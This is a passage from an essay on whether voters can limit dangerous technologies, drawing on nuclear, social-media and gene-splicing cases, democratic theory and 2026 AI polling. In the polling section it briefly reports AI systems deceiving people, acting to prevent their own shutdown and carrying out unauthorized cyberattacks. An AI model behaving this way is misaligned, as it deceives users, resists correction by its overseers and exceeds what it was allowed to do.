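American campaigners against nuclear weapons had a harder task, because no American vote could bind the Soviet Union. In 1979 Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, urged peace groups to ask both superpowers to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, rather than asking the United States to halt alone. The historian Lawrence Wittner reports in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that she expected the great majority of Americans to agree.

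Robert Dahl used nuclear weapons as his hard case for democracy because the subject is so technical, but the proposal for a nuclear freeze was simple enough to put on a ballot. An organizer interviewed in WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level* called ballot questions "a marvelous tool for educating people" because each one came with house meetings, rallies and television spots. Nearly a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and that autumn the freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it. According to the campaign group Nukewatch, about 18 million people voted and 60% said yes. In five polls from 1983, support for the freeze averaged 72%.

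The nuclear freeze movement produced very little law. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, and the Senate defeated a similar one. David Cortright, who led one of the allied peace organizations, concedes in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (2022) that the House measure was nonbinding, had been muddled by amendments, and did nothing to slow the buildup. President Ronald Reagan planned to raise the defence budget from $162 billion in 1981 to $343 billion in 1986. In 1984 he easily beat a Democratic opponent who had endorsed the freeze.

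Historians disagree about whether the nuclear freeze movement changed policy. Wittner thinks it did. Reagan's communications director recalled that many in the White House saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". In April 1982, shortly after the freeze resolution reached Congress, Reagan began saying publicly that nobody could win a nuclear war. In the autumn of 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in 1985, said that he had absorbed the demands of antiwar movements into his thinking. By the early 1990s both countries had stopped testing nuclear weapons and were reducing their arsenals.

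Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace*, believes Wittner gives the movement too much credit. Reagan had wanted to abolish atomic weapons since 1945, the buildup continued without a pause, and the movement had lost its force before the 1984 election, so it could hardly have driven the treaties of his second term. Peterson attributes part of its popularity to the recession, when voters saw social programmes shrink as military spending grew. He also notes that former members have written most of the movement's history. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) offers another explanation, that the Reagan and Bush administrations shaped the arms reduction talks to support American military primacy. If so, the United States may have signed the treaties for its own strategic reasons.

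Some statistical evidence supports Wittner. *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* analyses when the United States was willing to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War, and finds that protest was a significant factor in those decisions. But protesters could have pushed the government into talks, and officials could then have negotiated the treaty that suited them. On that reading, both sides are partly right, because the public influenced the decision to negotiate but did not control the terms of the treaty.

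The clearest victories came through the budget. Cortright credits a parallel campaign with helping to cut the planned number of MX missiles, a new long-range weapon, from 200 to 50. Congress later cut off money for nuclear tests. Laws like these bind a president, but they were much narrower than what the marchers had asked for.

### Social media

The public first encountered social media by using it, and for years most people saw little to object to. By the time many were worried, billions had accounts. In 2018 the public learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. In 2021 a former employee leaked Facebook's own research on how its products affected teenagers. The European Union adopted a broad law on online platforms in 2022, about 16 years after Facebook opened to the general public. Australia's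 minimum age of 16 for social media took effect at the end of 2025. In the United States, where most of the big companies are, the Senate passed a bill on children's online safety by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House let it lapse.

A vote of 91 to 3 suggests that there was enough concern to act. Part of the trouble was that people disagreed about what was wrong. Some wanted companies to remove more of what users post, and others wanted them to remove less. Researchers still argue about how much the platforms harm teenagers, and the companies hold most of the data that could settle the question. Users also had something to lose from limits on the platforms, unlike the Austrians who voted against a reactor that had not yet begun operating.

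### Did these publics stop the wrong things?

Two of the limits that worked best, those on modified crops and on nuclear power in Austria, may have been mistakes. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the evidence on modified crops and found no sign that they were riskier to eat than conventional ones. German reactors of the same type as Austria's Zwentendorf plant ran for decades without a major accident. Austria's utilities, meanwhile, built a coal-fired plant a few kilometres from Zwentendorf, and coal smoke kills people every year. *After the Referendum*, also from the Zwentendorf plant's website, puts the total cost of the unused reactor at 14 billion schillings, or just over €1 billion.

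Defenders of the votes can reply that the right to decide includes the right to make mistakes. If the public may reject only what experts already consider dangerous, it isn't deciding anything. Voters may also consider problems that a safety study leaves out, such as waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years or a food supply that depends on a few seed companies.

This seems right as a defence of the votes' legitimacy, but it helps Hibbard less, because his claim also depends on informed people wanting limits that fit the danger, and a legitimate decision can still be a mistake. The reply is also stronger when a mistake can be undone. Austrians could have voted again and opened the plant, with the loss of some years and some money. An unnecessary halt to AI could also be lifted, though too late for patients who died waiting for a treatment it delayed. If a public wrongly allowed a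 system that nobody could switch off, it could not undo the mistake or exercise its right to err again.

### What the cases have in common

The table compares the cases on five conditions that might explain the results, and adds frontier AI.

| Case | Harm people could see | Whom the limit must bind | Inspection | Speed of change | Foreign cooperation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, Cambridge | None | Two universities, later companies | Easy, by visiting laboratories | Fast | Not needed | Law within 8 months, with a way to update it |
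| Zwentendorf | None in Austria | One operator | Very easy | Slow | Not needed | Ban has held since 1978 |
| Modified crops, Europe | None proven | A few seed companies, many farmers | Easy, by testing plants | Slow | Not needed for farming | Little grown, much imported |
| Nuclear freeze | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Two governments | Partly possible by satellite | Moderate | Essential | No freeze law, disputed effect on treaties |
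| Social media | Widespread but disputed | A few large companies | Hard, since companies hold the data | Fast | Helpful | Late and patchy laws |
| Frontier AI | Some, such as cyberattacks | A few developers | Easy for buildings, hard for models | Very fast | Essential for the worst dangers | Undecided |

The last column shouldn't be read as a success rate. It shows three successes in five cases, but replacing Austria with Switzerland would make it two. Writers choose cases because something memorable happened in them, so they overlook the many technologies that nobody tried to limit, or that people tried to limit and failed without leaving a trace. The cases also influenced one another. A site occupation in Germany encouraged Austrian campaigners, and Kreisky froze the plans for a second reactor two days after Sweden's Social Democrats lost an election partly over nuclear policy. Hopeful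 writers can also easily choose hopeful cases. Verity Harding, who directs a project on AI and geopolitics at the University of Cambridge, draws on the space race and Britain's law on in vitro fertilization (IVF) to argue that citizens can shape AI. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) accepts that the IVF law may have been progressive but finds that she oversells it.

Subject to that warning, visible harm mattered less in these cases than one might expect. The public limited gene splicing in Cambridge before anyone there had fallen ill from it, and nuclear power in Austria before any reactor there had leaked. By contrast, everyone already knew what nuclear weapons do to a city. Later accidents such as Chernobyl helped keep limits in place. AI has already caused some visible harm, and these cases suggest that a public doesn't have to wait for a catastrophe before it acts.

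In nearly every case, including the failures, only a few organizations had to be restricted, so a small number is not sufficient for success. It probably helps, and AI has this advantage for now. AI would lose it if frontier models became open-weight, meaning that developers published the trained parameters and anyone with the hardware could run them.

The cases differ more clearly in how easily outsiders can inspect the technology. A health official can walk into a laboratory, and nobody can run a power plant unnoticed, but an outsider can't see what a platform's algorithm does to a fifteen-year-old. AI data centres are as conspicuous as Zwentendorf, so a rule on how much computing power a company may use would be comparatively easy to check. Hibbard wanted a rule on the machine's motives, which would be harder to check than anything in the table.

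The speed of AI development looks like the biggest obstacle to limiting it in the same way. Austria voted on its plant nine years after approving it, and the reactor didn't become more powerful in the meantime. The Cambridge board's study took four months. Simon Willison counted three jumps in AI models' ability in one year, and at that rate the models would have improved markedly during the study. The Collingridge dilemma, that a technology is easiest to control before people know what it will do, is also most severe when the technology changes this fast.

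Of the factors in the table, the need for foreign cooperation is the most clearly associated with failure, though the freeze is the only full example. Cambridge and Austria could each decide for themselves. How much this matters for AI depends on the danger. A country can regulate chatbots for children or automated welfare decisions on its own, but it can't protect itself alone from a superintelligence built elsewhere. The campaigners who modelled their 2026 movement on the freeze therefore face its biggest problem too.

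Timing is another condition, not listed in the table. In Cambridge, in Austria and on European farms, the public rejected the technology or accepted it only with restrictions before it was in general use there. With social media, the public tried to do this afterwards. Many people already rely on chatbots, so taking them away would be more like closing Facebook than leaving a reactor switched off. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so people could still refuse it in advance. Refusal was easier for the Austrians, because their reactor stood idle while they argued and nobody could have started it without their noticing.

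## Whether ordinary voters can judge a technical danger

The Cambridge board on gene splicing shows that ordinary residents can master a technical dispute if they have months to study it. Most voters will never have that long, and they hear about AI in passing, along with taxes, wars and housing prices. The first of the six premises is that they can still learn enough to judge what governments should do. Political theorists have argued about this for a century, mostly without AI in mind. Sceptics say that voters know little and have little reason to learn more, that their errors don't cancel out, and that the people they follow often mislead them. If all of that is true, perhaps somebody better qualified should decide.

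### Why voters know so little

Walter Lippmann, an American journalist, watched politics for a living and still couldn't keep up with it. In *The Phantom Public*, Lippmann (1925) reports that he had never met anyone, from presidents to professors, who came close to having an informed opinion on every public question. One new civics textbook he read listed twelve problems of the city in eleven pages but didn't explain how a citizen could follow them all while earning a living and raising children. He wrote that a voter who tried would be "as bewildered as a puppy trying to lick three bones at once". Lippmann expected little from more schooling, because public problems change faster than teachers can grasp them. The same difficulty applies to AI, since a lesson about it can go out of date within a school year.

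Lippmann gave the public a smaller job than the textbooks did. Insiders govern, and in a crisis the public should back whoever is willing to follow a workable rule against whoever is merely imposing his will. Voters can tell the two apart by coarse signs, without judging the merits of the dispute. With AI, one such sign might be whether a company lets outsiders test its models, since voters can notice a refusal without knowing what the tests involve. But Lippmann's public is also slow. It will "arrive in the middle of the third act", and if a power causes no crisis, the public leaves it alone until somebody else challenges it. That would be too late if people could not recover from the first crisis a superintelligence caused.

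The philosopher John Dewey, lecturing in 1926, accepted much of Lippmann's description but rejected his conclusion. Dewey thought ordinary people only have to judge how the facts that experts supply bear on their common concerns, and that nobody can tell how well they would do this until they get the facts without secrecy and propaganda. He also thought that experts who rule lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve. A shoemaker knows best how to mend a shoe, but only the wearer knows where it pinches, and elections force politicians to consult the people who live with their decisions. This is a good argument about harms that people feel, such as a lost job or a false accusation of fraud. It helps less with superintelligence, which hasn't harmed anyone yet. Dewey's point about secrecy applies well to AI, because the developers hold many of the relevant facts.

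The economist Anthony Downs attributed voters' ignorance to their incentives. In a passage of his 1957 book that the economics blogger DBx (2017) reprints, he observes that one vote "is lost in a sea of other votes". A voter therefore gets the same government whether or not she has studied the issues, so she leaves the studying to others, who do the same. If a good AI law would be worth $50,000 to her, and her vote has one chance in ten million of deciding whether it passes, learning which way to vote is worth at most half a cent to her.

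The expected benefit is much larger if she cares about other people. If the law is worth $100 to each of 300 million fellow citizens and she counts their gains as her own, the same tiny chance is worth $3,000, which would justify many evenings of reading. And many people never do this calculation. In Cato Unbound's *Ignorance Yes, Rational No* (2013), the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman agrees that voters are ignorant but denies that their ignorance is a calculated choice. He says the evidence is overwhelming that most don't realize how little their vote is likely to matter. Hibbard should hope that Friedman is right, because people who don't know what they are missing might listen to a campaign of public education, while those who have decided that politics isn't worth their time will ignore it.

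Downs (1957) adds in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* that ignorance makes influence unequal. Persuaders can sway uncertain voters with true but one-sided facts. Since gathering and spreading facts costs money, people with money influence more votes than they cast, and a government that wants to be re-elected has to give them extra weight. Frontier developers have plenty of money and know facts that nobody else does, and AI may make persuasion cheaper.

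### When ignorance cancels out

A group can still be wiser than its members. Risse, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy*, recalls Aristotle's argument that citizens who deliberate together can show a wisdom that none of them has alone. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved something similar about voting. Suppose that one of two options is right, and that each of *n* voters (an odd number) picks it with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right is the sum, for every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, of

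C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. If voters are only slightly better or worse than a coin, the results are as follows.

| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 51% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 49% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% |

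If each of 1,001 voters independently has a 51 percent chance of being right, about 510 will be right on average, ten more than half. The standard deviation is about 16, so the majority is often wrong by chance. Among 10,001 voters, the average lead over half is 100 and the standard deviation is only 50, because the lead grows in proportion to the number of voters while the standard deviation grows with its square root. Voters who know very little can therefore form a majority that is almost always right, and economic models show that under certain conditions this holds even when voters see no point in learning much. But the same arithmetic makes a large electorate almost always wrong if each voter is right slightly less than half the time.

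The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that voters' errors on economic questions often lean in the same direction. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), he disputes the idea that ignorant votes cancel out and leave the decision to the informed. If 10,000 of a million voters know the right answer and the rest toss coins, the coin tosses typically leave a margin of about a thousand votes either way, so the 10,000 decide. But if the others lean 51 to 49 towards the wrong answer, their margin of 19,800 votes is enough to defeat the informed voters.

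Caplan's main evidence is a 1996 survey in which about 1,500 ordinary Americans and 250 economists answered the same questions. The public was more pessimistic about the economy and more suspicious of markets and foreigners, and the gap remained after Caplan adjusted for differences such as income and political views. He explains the gap by adapting Downs, arguing that a voter loses nothing by holding a comforting false belief because her single vote won't change the policy. Critics reply that economists may share a bias too, so the gap doesn't establish which group is wrong. The public's error about AI is even harder to measure because there is no agreed expert answer to compare public opinion with. The direction of the error is also unclear, since films about robot uprisings could lead people to exaggerate the danger and years of using harmless chatbots could lead them to underrate it.

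Shared errors also violate Condorcet's assumption that voters judge independently. Suppose a popular misconception lowers every voter's chance of being right to 41% on one question in five, and the chance is 53.5% on the other four. The average is still 51%, but a majority of 10,001 voters is almost certain to be wrong on the question affected by the misconception. It is therefore right only 80% of the time instead of 98%, and adding another million voters wouldn't help.

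Copying has a similar effect. If the 10,001 voters divide about evenly among eleven commentators and vote as they say, there are only eleven independent judgments. The majority is then right just 53% of the time if each commentator is right 51% of the time, but 92% of the time if each is right 70% of the time. Voters who follow others can do much better or much worse than voters who think for themselves, depending on whom they follow.

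The political theorist Hélène Landemore trusts discussion more than counting votes. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she draws on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which people with different methods take turns working on one problem, each improving the solution until they get stuck. The best individual problem-solvers tend to think alike, so they get stuck in the same place. In a more varied group, somebody can usually continue from where the last person stopped. Landemore concludes that including more people can make a group smarter even if the newcomers are less able.

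The mathematician Abigail Thompson has criticized Hong and Page's theorem as trivial, and the model assumes that everyone wants the same thing and recognizes a better solution when shown one. People debating AI law disagree about both what they want and which solutions are better. The model also fits the Cambridge board, whose members deliberated together, much better than it fits millions of people voting alone. Landemore takes this problem seriously in her later work. As Risse notes, she argues that modern democracy was wrong to concentrate on representation and should have favoured small-scale decision-making with links to government. Supporters of mini-publics want roughly the same thing.

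### Whom voters follow

In 1988, Californians voted on five complicated insurance reform initiatives in the same election. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed those voters and found that poorly informed people who knew which initiatives the insurance industry supported voted much as well-informed people did. This worked because insurers and drivers want opposite things from a law on premiums, so a driver could infer most of what she needed to know from the industry's position. Before California's 2003 recall election, Lupia added in *Are the State's Voters Up to the Task?* that such shortcuts require enough competing endorsers, and that it especially helps voters to know who is paying for each side.

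The 1994 study's measure of knowledge could give people a higher score for leaving a question unanswered, which makes the comparison between the two groups less reliable. The study also assumes that well-informed people vote in line with their own preferences. When other researchers tested that assumption on a later California initiative, Proposition 7, voters who knew the facts about it were no better than others at voting in line with their preferences. If that is generally true, voting the way well-informed people do is weaker evidence that less-informed voters chose well.

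Lupia's shortcut would be harder to use with AI. In 1988 voters could treat the insurers as one party with one interest, but AI developers disagree in public, and Anthropic has proposed a safety law. A developer may support a rule because the rule is good or because it will burden smaller competitors more, and voters can't tell which from its endorsement alone. They would learn more by comparing the endorsement with the positions of people who have nothing to gain, such as academics without company funding.

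Political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels doubt that voters choose their guides for their reliability. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), they argue that most people choose a party because others of their religion, race, region or class support it, then adopt its positions and find reasons for them. They also argue that voters punish politicians for things nobody could have prevented. The book's best-known example is that President Woodrow Wilson lost votes in New Jersey beach communities in 1916 after shark attacks there. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall later examined many more shark attacks and found little sign that they affect elections. That makes the example doubtful, but the evidence for group loyalty is much broader.

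Party loyalty matters less when the parties have not taken sides on an issue, because voters then have to look elsewhere for guidance. In the United States, the parties may be starting to take sides on AI. President Trump opposes holding the industry back, while leading Democrats demand limits. If this continues, many Americans will soon have firm opinions on AI regulation based more on party loyalty than on an understanding of AI.

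### More votes for those who know more

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues from findings like these that justice favours giving more power to the knowledgeable if that would produce better decisions. He compares elections to jury trials. A defendant has a right not to go to prison on the verdict of jurors who ignored the evidence. The state also enforces high-stakes election results on everybody, including people who voted the other way, so Brennan thinks people should have a similar right not to live under incompetent decisions. He argues that most voters are too ignorant or biased to meet that standard. One system he considers would give extra votes to people who pass a test. In another, the state would collect votes along with a short quiz, then enact the public's enlightened preference, meaning what it would have chosen if it had answered every question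 correctly.

The argument depends on finding a test that identifies good judgment. People who score high on tests of political knowledge tend to be richer and better educated than average, and may vote for their own interests. Brennan answers that the state can reweight the votes to correct for these differences. But someone has to write the questions and choose the weights, and every party would want to control those decisions. A test on AI would also give extra votes to employees of the companies the law is meant to bind, since few people would score higher.

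Shaveko's *The democracy and substantive justice* makes a more general case against equal votes. It argues that governing takes certain virtues and skills, that some people inevitably have more of them than others, and that this calls the moral basis of universal suffrage into question. Few would deny that some people are better at governing, but it is much harder to show that anyone can reliably identify them and keep them honest once they have power.

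### Dahl's answer to the guardians

The political scientist Robert Dahl treated nuclear weapons as a hard case for democracy. In a 1953 essay excerpted by Arms Control Wonk (2016), he wrote that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy". Three decades later, in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, he asked whether guardians should take over.

Dahl (1985), in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from the book, first presents the case for guardianship as fairly as he can. The argument is that public affairs have become extremely complex, and that no decisions are more complex or dangerous than those on nuclear weapons. To decide well, rulers need to understand what is morally right, know the technical means of achieving it, and have the virtue to pursue the common good instead of their own. Few people have all three qualities, so those few should rule.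 Plato and Confucius held versions of this view, as did Lenin, whose party claimed special knowledge of the laws of history. Dahl admits that brutal and inept regimes have used the argument as an excuse, but he doesn't count that as a refutation, because democratic ideas would fail the same test.

Dahl first replies that nuclear policy raises moral questions, such as whether a nuclear war can ever be right, whether a country may threaten one to prevent one, which targets, if any, it may strike, and when it would be better to surrender. Physicists and generals have no special training in such questions, and Dahl suspects that working with the weapons may dull a person's moral sense.

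Technical knowledge is also less of a qualification than it seems. Nuclear policy draws on many subjects, and a specialist is a layman in all but one. Technical advice rests on assumptions about how the world works that no one has tested scientifically. When American planners decided to put several separately aimed warheads on each missile, critics warned, largely from common sense, that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, which made arms control harder. As late as 1982, the warning centre of the North American air defence command had no reliable emergency power supply. The case with the nuclear strike codes was supposed to be near the president at all times, but an official who had been in charge of it said no president could open it because only his aides had the combination.

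Dahl puts most weight on risk. He cites an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. Most people choose the first. When the same options are worded differently, most people choose the second, and experts switch as readily as everyone else.

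He then compares two defence strategies. The first is more likely to prevent nuclear war, but if it fails, nearly everybody in the country dies. With the second, war is more likely but would kill about a quarter of the population. Suppose the risk of war is 10% with the first and 40% with the second. The expected share of people killed is then about 10% in both cases. Someone who most wants to avoid war will prefer the first strategy, while someone who most wants to avoid the end of the country will prefer the second, and neither can work out from technical knowledge which aim should come first.

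Even if experts did know best, people would have to trust them with power they couldn't take back. Dahl accepts delegation, in which voters lend authority to officials and can recall it, but guardians could be removed only by revolution. The authoritarian regimes of the twentieth century claimed to be guardians. In his view, they showed that power corrupts, that subordinates tell unaccountable rulers what they want to hear, and that nobody has found a good way to select guardians or dismiss bad ones.

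This greatly reduces what voters have to know. They can leave model testing to an expert agency, provided they can judge how much risk the agency should accept and replace its leaders if those leaders fail.

### Whether the answer works for AI

Much of AI policy consists of the kind of choice Dahl had in mind. A licensing law might delay a cancer drug and lower the chance that people lose control of an AI system. A computer scientist has no special authority on how many years of delay are worth a one-percentage-point reduction in that chance.

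Experts can also miss questions that matter to everyone else. In 1975, scientists and policymakers met at Asilomar in California to discuss gene splicing, with hardly any public involvement. According to an article by three researchers in The Conversation, a broader meeting would probably have discussed cost and access as well as safety, and new gene therapies for sickle cell disease might now be affordable. The effect on prices is speculative, since drug prices have many causes, but patients would plausibly have asked about cost.

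But AI experts disagree about whether the worst danger exists, whereas nuclear experts agreed about the most important fact, which was what the bombs would do. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work that today's AI is built on. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and LeCun has dismissed the idea. The Conversation article comes from a University of Wisconsin–Madison group that surveyed almost 2,200 AI researchers in 2022. About 90% expected AI to have unintended consequences, and 76% thought society was not prepared for its effects. A voter can't tell from such general agreement whether to support a ban. The survey is also several years old, and many new models have been released since.

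This disagreement weakens the case for guardians, because somebody would have to choose which experts rule, and the choice would largely settle the policy. It is also a problem for Dahl, who shows that experts are not fit to rule alone but not that voters will assess the danger correctly. People may be entitled to decide whether a 1% risk of catastrophe is acceptable, but they can't work out for themselves whether the risk is 1% or, as Amodei suggested, 25%. Experts' estimates of the risk should count for more than the public's, even if they are rough.

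Experts who work for the developers are harder to trust. They may own shares in the company, which gives them a reason to play down risks that would justify strict laws. They could also have a reason to exaggerate the risks, since warning that a product may become all-powerful can help advertise it. An expert with either motive may still be right, but the public also needs experts who don't depend on the industry and have enough access to the models to check what the companies tell them.

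Dahl's claim that people learn from their mistakes is the part of his argument that applies least well to superintelligence, since there may be no second attempt. His defence of voters also covers only people who have a vote. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* argues that a single state can't govern nuclear weapons democratically, because most of the people the weapons could kill live elsewhere. An American law on superintelligence would have the same defect, however well informed Americans were.

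A superintelligence might become the guardian that Plato wanted. It could know far more than any committee of experts, so Dahl's examples of experts' blunders would be much weaker evidence against letting it rule. His objection to permanent power would still apply, and Sparrow's point that nobody could overthrow a superintelligence strengthens that objection.

### When more knowledge divides people

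Hibbard's remedy assumes that people who learn more about a danger will come to agree about it. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues tested a version of this assumption in 2012. They asked 1,540 American adults how serious a risk climate change was, and measured their scientific literacy and skill with numbers. On average, concern hardly changed as scores rose, although it should have increased if ignorance were the reason for lack of concern. Concern rose with scores among people with egalitarian values and fell among those who favoured free markets and traditional hierarchy, so the two groups differed most among people with the highest scores.

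In a later experiment, Kahan's team showed people figures on a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream did harm, because only 75% of its users got better, compared with 84% of the others. The large number of users who recovered makes this easy to miss, and people who were good with numbers were more likely to notice it. Other participants got the same numbers as figures on crime in cities that had or hadn't banned concealed handguns. With these figures, the numerate participants did much better when the correct answer suited their politics. Kahan's explanation resembles Downs's. One person's opinion on guns or climate has no effect on policy, but she can lose her friends' respect if she holds the wrong one, so she uses her intelligence to defend the opinion they share.

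Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have pointed out another explanation for such results. People on the two sides start with different beliefs, and someone with good reason to think that a gun law works may sensibly look harder at a table that shows otherwise, without putting loyalty before truth. A preregistered replication of the gun experiment in 2021 found no clear evidence that people who are good with numbers are more biased.

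In 2017, Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff found that Americans with more education and scientific knowledge were more divided along political or religious lines than those with less on climate change, human evolution and stem cell research, but not on nanotechnology or genetically modified food. These are correlations, but they suggest that knowledge divides people mainly when a subject is already tied to political or religious identity.

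Teaching people about AI could divide them, even if AI is still closer to nanotechnology than to climate change and there is time to reach people before they choose sides. In a 2009 experiment, Kahan and colleagues gave balanced information on nanotechnology to people who mostly knew little about it, and their views divided along cultural lines as they learned. Another of Kahan's studies, on a vaccine against a sexually transmitted virus, found that how people divided depended partly on whether the experts on each side seemed to share their values. The choice of teacher therefore matters as well as the content. Hibbard's movement would need conservatives who can explain the danger to conservatives before opposition to AI laws becomes a test of party loyalty.

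## What people know about AI, and what they want after learning more

By 2026 almost every American adult had heard of AI, and nearly two thirds thought it was developing too fast. But Hibbard's plan also requires people to want limits because of what they know, or at least to keep wanting them as they learn more.

### What people know

Pollsters often measure knowledge by asking people how much they know. In Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 48% said they had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022, and another 48% said they had heard a little. These self-reports are weak evidence of knowledge, because people can overstate what they have heard. When asked which technology first came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction.

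*What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey that showed 2,187 registered voters a list of technology companies and asked which ones they had heard of. To check whether people were claiming knowledge they didn't have, the researchers included a made-up company called Moros. Only 1.8% claimed to know it, so the other answers are probably mostly honest. At least 92% had heard of each of the old giants, such as Google and Amazon, compared with 74% for OpenAI, 47% for Anthropic and 15% for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Someone who recognizes a name may still have no idea what the company makes. Low recognition also limits the shortcuts Lupia studied, because the roughly half of voters who haven't heard of Anthropic can't learn anything from its position on a bill.

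*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults. About 74% agreed that an AI might be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer. The survey also found that 68% rejected the false claim that an AI connected to the internet never makes things up, which is better evidence of knowledge because it is easy to agree with a statement. People did worse on a statement about control. About 42% agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and only a third disagreed. Models have already carried out cyberattacks that nobody authorized, though one can defend the statement on the grounds that a person starts every system.

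Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey from the same autumn, found a similar pattern. In it, 2,000 adults said whether AI already had each of 16 abilities, or when it would. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, published the results. About 24% got at least 12 right, 61% got 8 to 11, and 15% got 7 or fewer. Most knew that AI can recommend films and translate. Just under half knew that it can deceive people, and fewer still knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown. So the public seems to know a fair amount about the everyday failings of chatbots, and less about the behaviour that worries people who fear losing control of AI.

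Many people also have a low opinion of how well AI thinks. In a YouGov poll from May 29 to June 1, 2026, 43% of Americans considered AI's thinking and reasoning worse than people's, 21% about the same and 17% better. That belief was already hard to defend for much specialized work, and it has become harder since. No person could have formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, as Anthropic's newest model did. But the question didn't specify a task or a model. About half of adults don't use chatbots, and 53% of the people Eom and colleagues surveyed had seen an AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. "Worse" may fairly describe the AI most people have encountered, even if it doesn't fit a frontier model. Some may also have been thinking of more than problem-solving, since 83% in the same poll agreed with the pope that AI doesn't know what love or friendship means.

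People worry about AI even though they underrate its intelligence, so most of their worry must come from something other than its intelligence.

### What people say they want

The most consistent finding is that people think AI is developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) draws on the same February survey, and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. Together with the YouGov poll, they show that this view changed little during 2026.

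| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, May–June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC (Labow), September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

The other columns vary more. When few people said they were unsure, more said that the pace was about right or too slow, so much of the support for the present pace may come from people without a settled view. Small changes in wording or timing also change the results. For example, YouGov got 71% when it asked a similar question three weeks earlier.

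The best evidence on regulation comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed most of the same people twice. It surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, and 1,241 of them answered both times. Asked whether government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, 65% said "too little" in the first wave and 68% in the second, a change within the margin of error. In each wave, 8% said "too much". In the second wave, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said "too little".

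Opinion on data centres changed much faster. Opposition to building new ones nearby rose from 49% to 61% in four months, and people who were surveyed both times shifted by about as much. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI didn't rise (78%, then 76%). Perhaps people learned something specific about data centres that the general question didn't measure. If not, a strong demand grew without much growth in knowledge.

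The worries behind these answers are mostly about everyday life. In the summer, Annenberg found that 69% expected AI to harm personal privacy over the next ten years, 61% children's safety online, and 58% jobs. Many people also fear losing control of AI. Most respondents to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll of 2,051 adults, worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried about people using models to harm others. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for government to keep AI under human control. But only 22% told YouGov they agreed with Yudkowsky's claim that if anybody builds a superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, and half disagreed.

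People want the government to regulate AI, but most doubt it will do so well. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence that the US government would regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. Some of this distrust looks partisan. Between 2024, when a Democrat was president, and 2026, when a Republican was, distrust of government on AI rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The change of president is a more likely explanation than the two groups learning opposite things about regulation in those two years.

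The evidence is mixed on whether party loyalty has come to dominate opinion on AI, which matters a great deal if Kahan is right. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports whether people thought Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Donald Trump. About 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have done better on AI regulation, and this 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight. Democrats and Republicans are much closer on what government should do than on who should do it, and the gap in the share answering "too little" stayed about the same between Annenberg's two waves.

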